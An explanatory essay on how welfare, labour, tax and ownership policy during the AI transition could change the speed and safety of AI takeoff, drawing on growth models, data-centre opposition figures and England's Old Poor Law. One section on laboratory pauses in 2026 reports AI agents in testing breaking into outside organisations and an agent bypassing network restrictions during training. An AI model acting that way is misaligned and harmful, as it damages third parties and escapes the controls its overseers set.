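# How social policy during the AI transition affects the speed and safety of AI takeoff

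## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Governments usually treat unemployment benefits, retraining, labour law and the taxes that fund them as ways to help people who lose work to artificial intelligence (AI). These social policies could also change how quickly companies build more capable AI, how carefully they do it, and who holds power afterwards.

Suppose two countries reach the same AI capability in the same month, and firms in both begin replacing insurance clerks with software. In the first country, a dismissed clerk receives most of her old wage for two years and can take a publicly funded training course. In the second, she receives a small benefit for three months. How might AI progress differ between the two countries two years later?

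Several conflicting answers are plausible. Clerks in the second country may organise and win a law that delays new data centres, slowing AI progress there. Progress may instead slow in the first country, if it supports its clerks with a tax on AI that leaves its AI companies less to invest. Or the first country's clerks, with their income safe, may lose interest in what the AI companies are doing, so that progress there is faster and fewer people are watching. There may also be no difference, because both countries buy their AI from companies in a third country and neither benefit system affects those companies.

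The two countries differ in their interim arrangements, which are the welfare, retraining, labour-market, tax and ownership rules in force between today and transformative AI. "Interim" means that the rules apply during this period, though some may well outlast it. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to or greater than that of the Industrial Revolution.

### When takeoff starts, how fast it runs and how safe it is

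Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and its speed is how long that takes. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, making progress rapid and self-reinforcing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that, on the trends of early 2025, the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year. Once the AI contribution matched the human one, the total would start growing at close to the AI rate, and the paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. This conclusion extrapolates from trends that may not last. The paper projects that the largest training runs will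 meet limits on power and other inputs after growing roughly another 10,000-fold.

"Slowing AI down" can mean a later start or a longer takeoff, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that in one world takeoff begins in 2030 and lasts five years. In another, restrictions delay it until 2034, but chips accumulate during the wait and takeoff then lasts only one year. Both worlds have the same AI in 2035, but people in the second had four more years to prepare before takeoff and only a fifth of the time to react during it. A policy that delays the start of takeoff may therefore leave its speed unchanged or even increase it.

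Safety is a separate outcome. A takeoff is safe to the extent that people keep control of the AI systems, avoid catastrophic misuse of them, and don't end up under the permanent rule of whoever owns them. Speed affects safety because human institutions don't accelerate along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. But a slow takeoff isn't automatically safe. Careless developers with ten years could do worse than careful ones with three, and the paper doesn't claim that rapid progress is worse overall than progress at the ordinary pace.

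The same paper's argument about timing matters more for social policy than its growth rates do. AI systems may help solve some problems once they are capable enough, so people can leave those problems for later. But some solutions are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion, and the paper's examples include agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions. If that is right, the rules a country has in place beforehand are unusually important.

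### Building AI and using it

Development is building more capable AI, and deployment is using it in the economy, and the two can move at very different rates. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about jobs to this gap. Some forecasters expect capabilities to improve rapidly and employers to adopt AI easily, so they expect much white-collar work to disappear within about a decade. Others doubt both. They point out that factory owners needed more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity, and they expect offices to be similarly slow. A third group expects AI to create more work than it removes. A person can also believe that AI will improve very fast but that most firms will take decades to reorganise around it.

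Most labour policy affects only the deployment of AI. A law that forbids clinics from replacing therapists with AI restricts what clinics may buy, but the company that trains the underlying model continues as before. Retraining grants and unemployment benefits are even further removed from AI development.

Development and deployment aren't fully separate, though. AI companies pay for development partly with what they earn from deployment, so a rule that shrinks the market for AI could eventually shrink the budget for building it. AI laboratories are also workplaces, and when an AI system takes over an AI researcher's work there, that deployment affects AI development generally. A labour law covering software engineers might apply to such a laboratory, while one covering therapists would not.

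Taxes can affect AI development more directly. A compute tax is a tax on AI hardware, so it raises the cost of both training new models and running existing ones. A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, named after the small units of text in which developers meter that use. It falls on customers first and affects development only through developers' revenue.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

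Interim arrangements vary, so it helps to sort them by purpose. *Getting to all-of-the-above*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | Aim | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs and buy time | Illinois laws against using AI in place of community-college teachers and mental-health professionals | Law since 2025 |
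| Steers | Influence employers and workers toward choices that leave workers less vulnerable | New York bills that would tax firms for replacing workers, or withhold subsidies from them | Bills |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm from lost work and income | New Jersey bills for a "right to retraining" | Bills |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work, or who owns the wealth that AI produces | Capital accounts for every American, from the AI company Anthropic | Proposal |

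Brookings describes brakes as a way to slow automation without undermining AI development. The aim is clear, but whether brakes would achieve it needs evidence, since slower automation could reduce AI laboratories' revenue and so slow their work somewhat.

The line between brakes and steers is also less firm than the table makes it look. A tax on replacing workers counts as a steer, but a heavy enough tax would stop the replacement altogether. The economist David Autor, who has proposed a programme of "pro-worker" AI with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, distinguishes them by intention. Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in February, "We are not advocating for slowing things down." He wants developers to build tools that make nurses and doctors more effective, which would change the direction of AI but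 might not affect its speed.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people as pay for work rather than to owners of capital. It may fall if AI does more of the work, which is a concern because most households live on wages. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone a share of capital or company ownership, which pays an income. The two could pay a person the same amount each month, but a UBI recipient depends on the government to keep paying, whereas a UBC recipient owns the capital that produces the income. That difference could matter much more if most people can no longer earn a living.

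The capital accounts that Anthropic (2026) set out in its June economic policy framework are a version of UBC. They would start with children, young adults entering work and workers in the jobs most at risk, and would eventually cover all working-age adults. Their funding could include shares in AI companies. Anthropic wants the accounts to start before any disruption is visible, because the balances need years to compound.

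The rest of the framework is tied to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, governments would prepare. At about 10%, they would expand unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would support rules to "manage the pace of displacement", provided they applied equally to every firm. For unemployment beyond historical peaks, the framework lists UBI and levies on tokens or compute as options to study, but does not yet endorse them. So a leading AI developer has said it would accept slower deployment in a severe downturn. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the scope of such rules, describes them as covering firms that replace workers, but not the building of more capable models.

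### Five ways social policy could affect AI

Five paths might lead from interim arrangements to AI itself.

- Public resistance: job losses could produce a backlash, meaning organised public or political resistance to AI, from protest and voting to restrictive law, and generous benefits might prevent it.
- Investment incentives: taxes, wages and benefits change what a firm gains by replacing a worker with AI, and therefore what AI companies can expect to earn from the next model.
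- Appetite for risk: people who own a slice of the gains might push for faster progress, or might grow more cautious because they have more to lose.
- Quality of regulation: a government in the middle of an employment crisis might write bad AI rules in a hurry, or might at last find the votes for good ones.
- Lasting shifts of power: rules on benefits and ownership that were meant to be temporary could settle who has money and influence once human labour is worth less.

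The first path rests on the compensation hypothesis, the claim that people resist disruptive change less when those who lose from it are compensated. The idea has support from different sides of the debate about AI and jobs. Tawil reports that even most of those who expect AI to create jobs want governments to monitor its effects on workers, so that a limited shock doesn't cause a wider political reaction. Whether benefits and retraining actually reduce resistance is an empirical question.

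The last path involves path dependence, which means that the final outcome depends on earlier choices that become hard to reverse. Tawil notes that policymakers already face path-dependent decisions about taxation, training, social programmes and education, without knowing which AI forecast is right. Anthropic's framework concedes that measures suited to a temporary shock could tie income more tightly to employment, a tie that a country might need to loosen if demand for human labour fell permanently.

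### The labour market in late 2026

Mass unemployment has not appeared. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, the group that does much of the office work AI is expected to threaten, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The United States has not moved past the first tier on Anthropic's scale.

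The low unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat stronger than it is. In the bureau's household survey, slightly fewer people were in work than a year before, and unemployment fell because the labour force had shrunk by about a million. Employers' payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, after average gains of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) partly attributes the low unemployment to immigration limits and retirements, which leave fewer people competing for work. For now, AI is also creating construction jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier.

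The clearest warning sign is in the employment of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in "AI-exposed" occupations, where AI could do or assist with many of the tasks, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no economy-wide displacement.

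That 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not a 19% unemployment rate. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. These results are compatible with the 19% shortfall if young people who miss out on exposed jobs find other ones, perhaps worse ones.

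European evidence is mixed in a similar way. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen further in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively was similar to that at other firms. Since late 2022, this hiring had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed jobs and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to an interview with Bertheau (2026) in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?*. Firms were cutting back on new hires more than they were dismissing existing staff.

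Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI has fallen 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 people to 239,000, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). But over the same period, total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed German occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed, which is odd if AI is simply destroying jobs. Infobae also reports a study by the EU agency Eurofound, which covered all 27 member states up to 2025 and did not confirm a disproportionate effect on the young. Hiring had slowed by a similar proportion for workers aged 30 to 49.

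Canadian data are the best reason to be cautious about blaming AI for the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had fallen more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could most easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%). Tariffs, changes in immigration and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also affected young workers in the same years, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of AI.

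About three-quarters of adults already fear that AI will eliminate jobs, according to a Brookings average of several polls. State legislators have begun passing laws that slow AI, though some of these laws are motivated as much by consumer safety as by employment. If social policy affects AI through politics today, it does so mostly through people's expectations of job losses.

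## How could social policy reach the speed of AI research?

Social policy may not be able to affect the speed of AI research. A handful of laboratories do most of the research that makes AI more capable, and benefits for laid-off workers have no obvious effect on that work. If AI systems take over the research and improve quickly, takeoff could be over before most employers have reorganised their offices, and well before voters have responded to layoffs. The labour market has changed slowly so far, with no mass unemployment four years after the release of ChatGPT.

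Institutions generally lag behind fast-changing technology, and research may speed up more in some fields than in others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that it will accelerate most in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, and least in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so AI research could be among the first fields to speed up.

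AI laboratories need revenue from customers, money from investors, buildings with a power supply, and laws that let them operate. Social policy might affect all four, and it could start doing so years before takeoff. Whether that is enough to change the speed of AI research depends on how long takeoff lasts and how much new hardware it requires.

### Software that improves itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI accelerates its own progress through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. The Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this feedback loop.

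A simple version uses two quantities. R is all the AI research done so far, and S is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. Suppose S = R^r, where a higher r means that the same percentage increase in research improves software more. Doubling R then multiplies S by 2^r, which is about 2.3 if r is 1.2 and 1.7 if r is 0.8.

Now let AI do all the research. With the chips fixed, software that is twice as good is like having twice as many researchers, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

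dR/dt ∝ S = R^r

Each time S doubles, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last because the easier ideas are gone. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, or about 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2 and 1.19 times as long at r = 0.8. Even with AI doing all the work, progress accelerates if r is above 1 but slows down if r is below 1.

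The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes three months, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 74 months |

The thousandfold improvement happens within one two-year Congress at r = 1.2 and takes about three at r = 0.8. The equation can't hold forever, because at r = 1.2 it gives infinitely good software after about 27 months, and real software would reach some limit before then. The outcome also depends on the starting speed, so Forethought's model includes the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research.

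Nobody knows r well enough to say which row applies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that r could exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates r separately for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates range from below 1 to above it. The essay also cautions that these estimates rely on poor measures of how much research went in and how much the software improved.

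Another objection to the assumption of fixed chips is that researchers need chips to run experiments. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same hardware, many of them might be left waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate over whether this bottleneck would prevent an explosion driven by software alone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a partial answer, which is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips may support more and more of them. If these gains don't remove the bottleneck, the people who decide where data centres go and who gets electricity will keep some control over the pace of research.

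### What a limit on hardware would do

Suppose the computing power available to a laboratory grows fourfold a year. This is close to the real trend for large training runs, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts at about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If a restriction cuts the growth to twofold for two years, a laboratory that started with one unit ends up with 4 units instead of 16. It then needs one more year at the old rate to reach 16, so two years of restriction delay the laboratory by one year.

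The delay is shorter if software also improves. The same paper estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model about threefold a year. With hardware growing fourfold a year, effective computation grows twelvefold. The restriction still sets the laboratory back by a factor of four, but the laboratory catches up in a little under seven months. If AI researchers raised the software gain to a hundredfold a year, it would catch up in under three months.

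This arithmetic assumes that software improves just as fast with fewer chips, which is disputed in the bottleneck debate. If having fewer chips limits experiments, software progress slows too and the delay is longer.

A building ban also affects only chips that have not yet been installed. A software explosion would run on existing chips, and a data centre that takes two years to build would contribute little to an explosion that lasts 19 months. Switching off chips that are already running would slow the explosion far more. If the pace of research is proportional to both the hardware in use and the software, turning off three-quarters of the chips makes every doubling take four times as long. A building ban leaves existing chips running, so it has to come early to have much effect.

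### Customers and investors

Labour policy can raise or lower an AI laboratory's budget by changing how much AI employers buy. If the law makes it expensive to replace workers, employers will probably buy less. Generous benefits for dismissed workers may have the opposite effect, because employers may then face less resistance to layoffs.

Social policy may have a modest effect on the speed of AI research when it works through developers' budgets. Suppose a hypothetical developer has a budget of 100, with 60 from revenue and 40 from investors. Half of the revenue comes from employers who use AI to replace staff, and a new labour law cuts those sales by a fifth, so the developer loses 6. If its computing power is proportional to its budget and would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the loss sets it back about 16 days. At that growth rate, even a one-off cut of half the budget would set it back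 only six months.

Investors could make more difference. They decide how much to invest based on what they expect the developer to earn several years from now, and a mild law may lead them to expect harsher ones. If the investors in this example halve their contribution, the budget falls by 26 in total and the delay grows to about two and a half months. The delay grows further if this happens every year, because the policy then reduces the growth rate.

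But some of the companies involved could keep funding AI even if a labour law reduced their sales of it to insurers. The largest technology companies were expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap News figures in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their share from advertising, and Amazon from shopping and cloud computing, and the law would hardly affect those businesses. A developer that relies on outside investors is more exposed, although it too can sell to customers in countries without such a law.

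### Electricity, land and local votes

Organised opposition has affected AI most visibly through data centres, though estimates of the effect vary by source. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) reports its total for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives its figures for early 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its second-quarter figures. Two other research firms, Relae and Heatmap Pro, count cancellations. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives Relae's figures, and Random Lengths News gives Heatmap Pro's.

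| Counted by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
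| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |

Heatmap Pro's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so none of these totals is precise. Heatmap considers its own numbers an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. A delayed project may go ahead later, so the Data Center Watch figures are a poor measure of lost capacity.

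The losses are noticeable but not yet crippling compared with what developers plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts planned investment at about $3 trillion, in 3,146 US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion is about 9% of that, and the roughly $1 trillion of investment facing sustained or meaningful opposition is about a third. The comparison is rough, since the two firms don't track the same projects, and a developer who loses in one county may build in the next. The cancelled projects seem to be larger than usual, averaging $4 billion in Relae's count, compared with just under $1 billion for the projects that Industrial Info Resources tracks.

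The data centre projects cancelled in 2025 would have used little electricity compared with forecast demand. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, and that BloombergNEF forecasts US data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Construction has kept growing despite the backlash, but current spending mostly reflects earlier approvals, so the effect of the 2026 rejections will show up later.

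Local opposition can stop a data centre quickly. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the city council stopped a proposal less than two weeks after it became public, at a meeting that drew more than 300 people to a room built for 80. But that proposal covered just 27,000 square feet, a fraction of the size of the largest sites, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later anyway, according to Fortune.

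Judging by residents' stated motives, better unemployment benefits would probably not have changed either vote. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. When they mention jobs, it is largely because a finished data centre employs so few people. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, reports both anger about AI layoffs and signs against data centres in suburbs near Philadelphia, but the complaints she lists about the buildings are noise, water and power. Residents whose electricity bills have gone up need a different tariff, and in July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill meant to protect households from the cost of grid upgrades for data centres.

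There is some evidence for a broader grievance. Janine Yorio, chief executive of Community Digital Technologies, told MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* that data centres have become the most visible representation of the AI industry, and that people expect "to be brought along with the AI economy". If she's right, some people oppose their local data centre because it's the only part of AI they get to vote on. A policy that shared AI's gains might soften their opposition, but a cheaper tariff alone would not. Counts of cancelled projects don't distinguish these people from opponents whom a cheaper tariff would satisfy.

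Developers who lose to local opposition in the United States won't necessarily find it easier to build abroad. Opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*, which also reports months of protest in a district of Seoul. Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal says in the article that operators spend heavily before they get permission, which gives a community considerable power over a $10 billion project.

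### From local votes to national law

A statewide or national law would leave developers with fewer places to go. In July 2026, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction in all but one (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*).

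Texas could matter most because about 25% to 30% of planned US capacity is expected to be there, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt all approvals until the legislature acts, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Suppose a laboratory would have quadrupled its capacity in one year, but a freeze removed 30% of the addition and nobody built the lost capacity elsewhere. Its capacity would grow 3.1-fold instead, a delay of about two months.

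One federal bill explicitly connects social policy to the pace of AI. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress has passed laws that meet a list of conditions. These include "policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" and a share for the American people in the wealth that AI companies generate. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, to keep the work from moving abroad.

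Under this bill, passing social policy would be one of the conditions for resuming construction. A Congress that wanted AI to advance quickly would have a reason to pass generous labour and ownership laws, since refusing would prolong the freeze. Compensation alone wouldn't meet the bill's conditions. A UBI paid for by AI companies might satisfy the one about sharing wealth, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from losing a job. The new laws would also have to require federal approval of AI products before release and create a local right to reject data centres, among other things.

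The bill's prospects were very poor but have improved. In March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. In July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, found little interest in Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and two weeks later several of their leading House members called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). President Trump, who has backed the expansion of data centres, can still veto a moratorium.

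Before the midterms, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gave an interview to the podcast ChinaTalk that bears on the timing objection. He thinks politicians will act before there is mass unemployment. A rise of one percentage point in the unemployment rate could be enough, or a single story about 20,000 layoffs that companies blame on AI, particularly if those laid off are young graduates whose parents had expected them to do well. He predicted that politicians would watch the midterms and then feel obliged to legislate in 2027. He also thought the midterms might be fairly quiet on AI, but they weren't, so the politics is if anything moving faster than he predicted.

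This answers part of the objection, because legislators can act on expected job losses. But a construction ban passed in 2027 would mainly affect data centres due to open in 2028 or later. If laboratories could by then improve AI using the chips they already had, the ban would come too late to have much effect.

### The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

Leading laboratories slowed some of their research in 2026 because of security incidents, not social policy. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

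Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed OpenAI's pause to an agent that bypassed network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites.

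Neither company was responding to layoffs or to a labour law. They acted within weeks, faster than Congress could have, and they paused training directly instead of limiting what they could build two years later. Most of the pauses were short and partial, but a public that already resents AI companies over jobs could push for a longer one after a future security incident, and that pressure might make it harder for a company to resume.

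### If AI turns out to be a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades rather than in a sudden takeoff. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a useful product, and organisations have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. On this view, institutions set the pace at which AI spreads through the economy, so labour law and retraining would have plenty of time to shape that spread.

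The main reply is that AI research could speed up enormously while most offices carried on as before. A hospital that adopts AI has to deal with regulators, insurers and staff who may not want it. A laboratory that automates its own research has expert users, few outside rules and a strong incentive to succeed, and it doesn't need anyone else to adopt the technology. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that even AI research needs slow contact with the outside world, since a developer learns which systems are useful by watching people use them, and pays for the next system with what those people spend. That answer is somewhat persuasive today, but it becomes less so as AI systems learn to generate and check their own research problems.

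If AI research were fast but diffusion slow, few people would have lost their jobs by the time takeoff began, so benefits and retraining would reach few people and do little to reduce anger. Any earlier resistance would come from people who feared for their jobs or disliked a nearby data centre. Social policy is more likely to change the speed of research if jobs disappear, or people become convinced that they will, while laboratories still need new chips and outside investment.

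## Did poor relief help or hinder the Industrial Revolution?

England had a nationwide welfare system for a century and a half before the Industrial Revolution, and kept it while machines took over much of the spinning, weaving and threshing. This is the closest historical case of social policy affecting a technological takeoff. Poor relief probably made eighteenth-century England somewhat calmer. There is some evidence that it encouraged invention, but almost none that it did so by preventing riots.

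### Who paid and who received

Under the Old Poor Law, which lasted from 1601 to 1834, every parish had to support its own poor, and the destitute had a legal right to help. Parishes raised the money with a tax on the rental value of local land and buildings, and could increase it when more people needed help. Most recipients lived at home rather than in a poorhouse. Poor relief elsewhere in Europe depended more on donations and local officials' discretion.

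England's poor relief system was large for its time. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) estimates that relief cost 0.7% of GDP in 1750 and 1.7% in 1803, when 11.4% of the population received it. In the 1780s, England spent about 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France did.

Spending also varied widely within England. In the early nineteenth century, farming counties spent more per person than industrial ones. George Boyer, cited in *Risk, Institutions and Growth* (Greif, Iyigun and Sasson, 2011), attributes the difference to local politics. Farmers who hired labourers had enough power in their parishes to make other taxpayers share the cost of supporting those labourers when there was no work.

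Some contemporaries believed a version of the compensation hypothesis. Sir Frederick Eden, who published a survey of the English poor in 1797, accepted that new machines threw industrious people out of work, but he thought the machines made the country richer. He wanted relief to soften the losses without holding back the machines. He wrote that the alternative was to copy the Turks, who he said kept out the printing press to protect copyists' jobs.

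### Relief and food riots

*Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012) compares poor relief with food riots in 39 English counties. It measures relief at six dates between 1685 and 1815 and counts the riots in each county from each date to the next, with the last count ending in 1830. A typical county had 0.78 food riots a year and £0.37 of relief per person. In the main estimate, an extra £0.29 of relief per person (one standard deviation) is associated with 0.41 fewer riots a year, or 53% fewer than in a typical county.

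That result depends heavily on the method. The table shows several of their estimates, converted into the effect of an extra two shillings (£0.10) per person a year. All of these estimates also adjust for population, wealth, earlier riots and how much of the county worked outside farming.

| Riots in | Also adjusts for | Change in food riots per county | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
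| 1686–1830 | Region | 0.14 fewer a year | Only at the 10% level |
| 1686–1830 | Region and nationwide trends | 0.10 fewer a year | No |
| 1686–1814 | Region and nationwide trends | 0.27 fewer a year | Only at the 10% level |
| 1686–1814 | County and nationwide trends | 0.01 fewer a year | No |
| 1686–1814 | County and nationwide trends, in a model designed for counts | 25% fewer | Yes |
| 1816–1830 | Region | 0.16 more a year | Only at the 10% level |

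The estimates that adjust for county are the most informative because they compare each county with itself at other dates, which removes lasting differences such as soil or distance from London. With this adjustment, an ordinary regression shows almost no effect, while a model designed for counts shows a large one. The larger figure deserves more weight because count models suit rare events better, but a robust effect would probably appear in both. The significance tests for the estimates that adjust only for region are unreliable because they treat England as three regions, which is too few.

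The calming effect had faded by the early nineteenth century, and after 1815 the counties with more relief had more riots. Greif and Iyigun's explanation follows Thomas Malthus, who argued that relief encouraged poor people to marry and have children, which eventually increased the number of workers and lowered their wages. In their 2013 paper, they find that relief was associated with slower population growth at first and faster growth later, with the shift occurring between 1774 and 1805. When they model the effect on riots as changing steadily over time, it shrinks but doesn't reverse until after 1834. Relief may therefore have stopped reducing unrest without increasing it, but it was no longer reducing it much by the time farm labourers began breaking threshing machines in 1830.

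### Did relief cause the calm?

Parishes tended to spend more on relief after bad harvests and riots, when unrest was already more likely. The estimates may therefore understate how much relief reduced unrest.

Other problems could make relief look more effective than it was. Rich counties could afford more relief and may have rioted less anyway. Greif and Iyigun adjust for wealth, but they have no wealth figures between 1693 and 1803, so they interpolate. For most dates, they also measure relief by the total a county raised in local taxes, only part of which went to the poor.

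Some of the rest paid for law enforcement, so repression could explain part of the calm. Counties that spent more on relief per person also spent more on law enforcement (a correlation of 0.64). Greif and Iyigun adjust for this spending and find no significant effect on riots, but they lacked records for many counties and entered zero for them. Scotland didn't adopt the Old Poor Law, and the authorities there put down riots by force. England also relied more on force as it cut relief later in the nineteenth century.

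Greif and Iyigun also looked at protests over land, which they expected relief to affect much less, but these protests increased with relief. One possible reason is enclosure, where landowners fenced off fields and commons that villagers had used. This could have left more people needing relief and given them a reason to protest. Similarly, some other unmeasured change could have raised relief while reducing food riots.

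To deal with such problems, Greif and Iyigun (2013) isolate the part of relief that can be predicted from a county's usable land and its losses in the Black Death. They still find that relief reduced unrest, but they concede that neither predictor is particularly strong. Both also predict riots after adjusting for relief, so they may have affected unrest through something other than relief.

Food riots are an indirect measure of resistance to technology, since the crowds mostly wanted cheaper food. Of 101 major English riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, Greif and Iyigun classify 21 as food riots and only 13 as resistance to new technology. Relief could have prevented many of the food riots without making people more willing to accept machines.

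### Relief and invention

Poor relief could have encouraged innovation in two ways. People who tried a new method and failed could get support from their parish, and people who lost work to a new method had less reason to attack those who introduced it.

The inventor John Kay's experience illustrates the second danger. In July 1733 he formed a partnership in Colchester to make his flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. By September the local weavers had petitioned the King to stop him, even though the Old Poor Law had been in force for 132 years. Kay later moved to France, but English weavers eventually adopted the shuttle despite the early resistance.

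Greif and Iyigun use patents to test whether relief increased innovation. In one kind of statistical model, an extra £0.10 of relief per person is associated with about 15% more patents. In another, the estimates range from 10% to 19% but are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The proposed explanation is that poor relief reduced riots and fewer riots led to more patents, but riots have no statistically significant effect on patents in any of the estimates. One more riot a year is associated with 1% to 6% fewer patents, with a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points either way. When Greif and Iyigun estimate both steps together, relief no longer predicts fewer riots. Yet they write in the abstract of their published article, *Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth* (2013), that instability "negatively influenced innovations". The estimates are too imprecise to establish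 that claim or rule it out.

The periods don't match well either. The patent records start in 1797, about when relief was losing its calming effect, so the study doesn't measure innovation for most of the century in which relief seems to have prevented riots.

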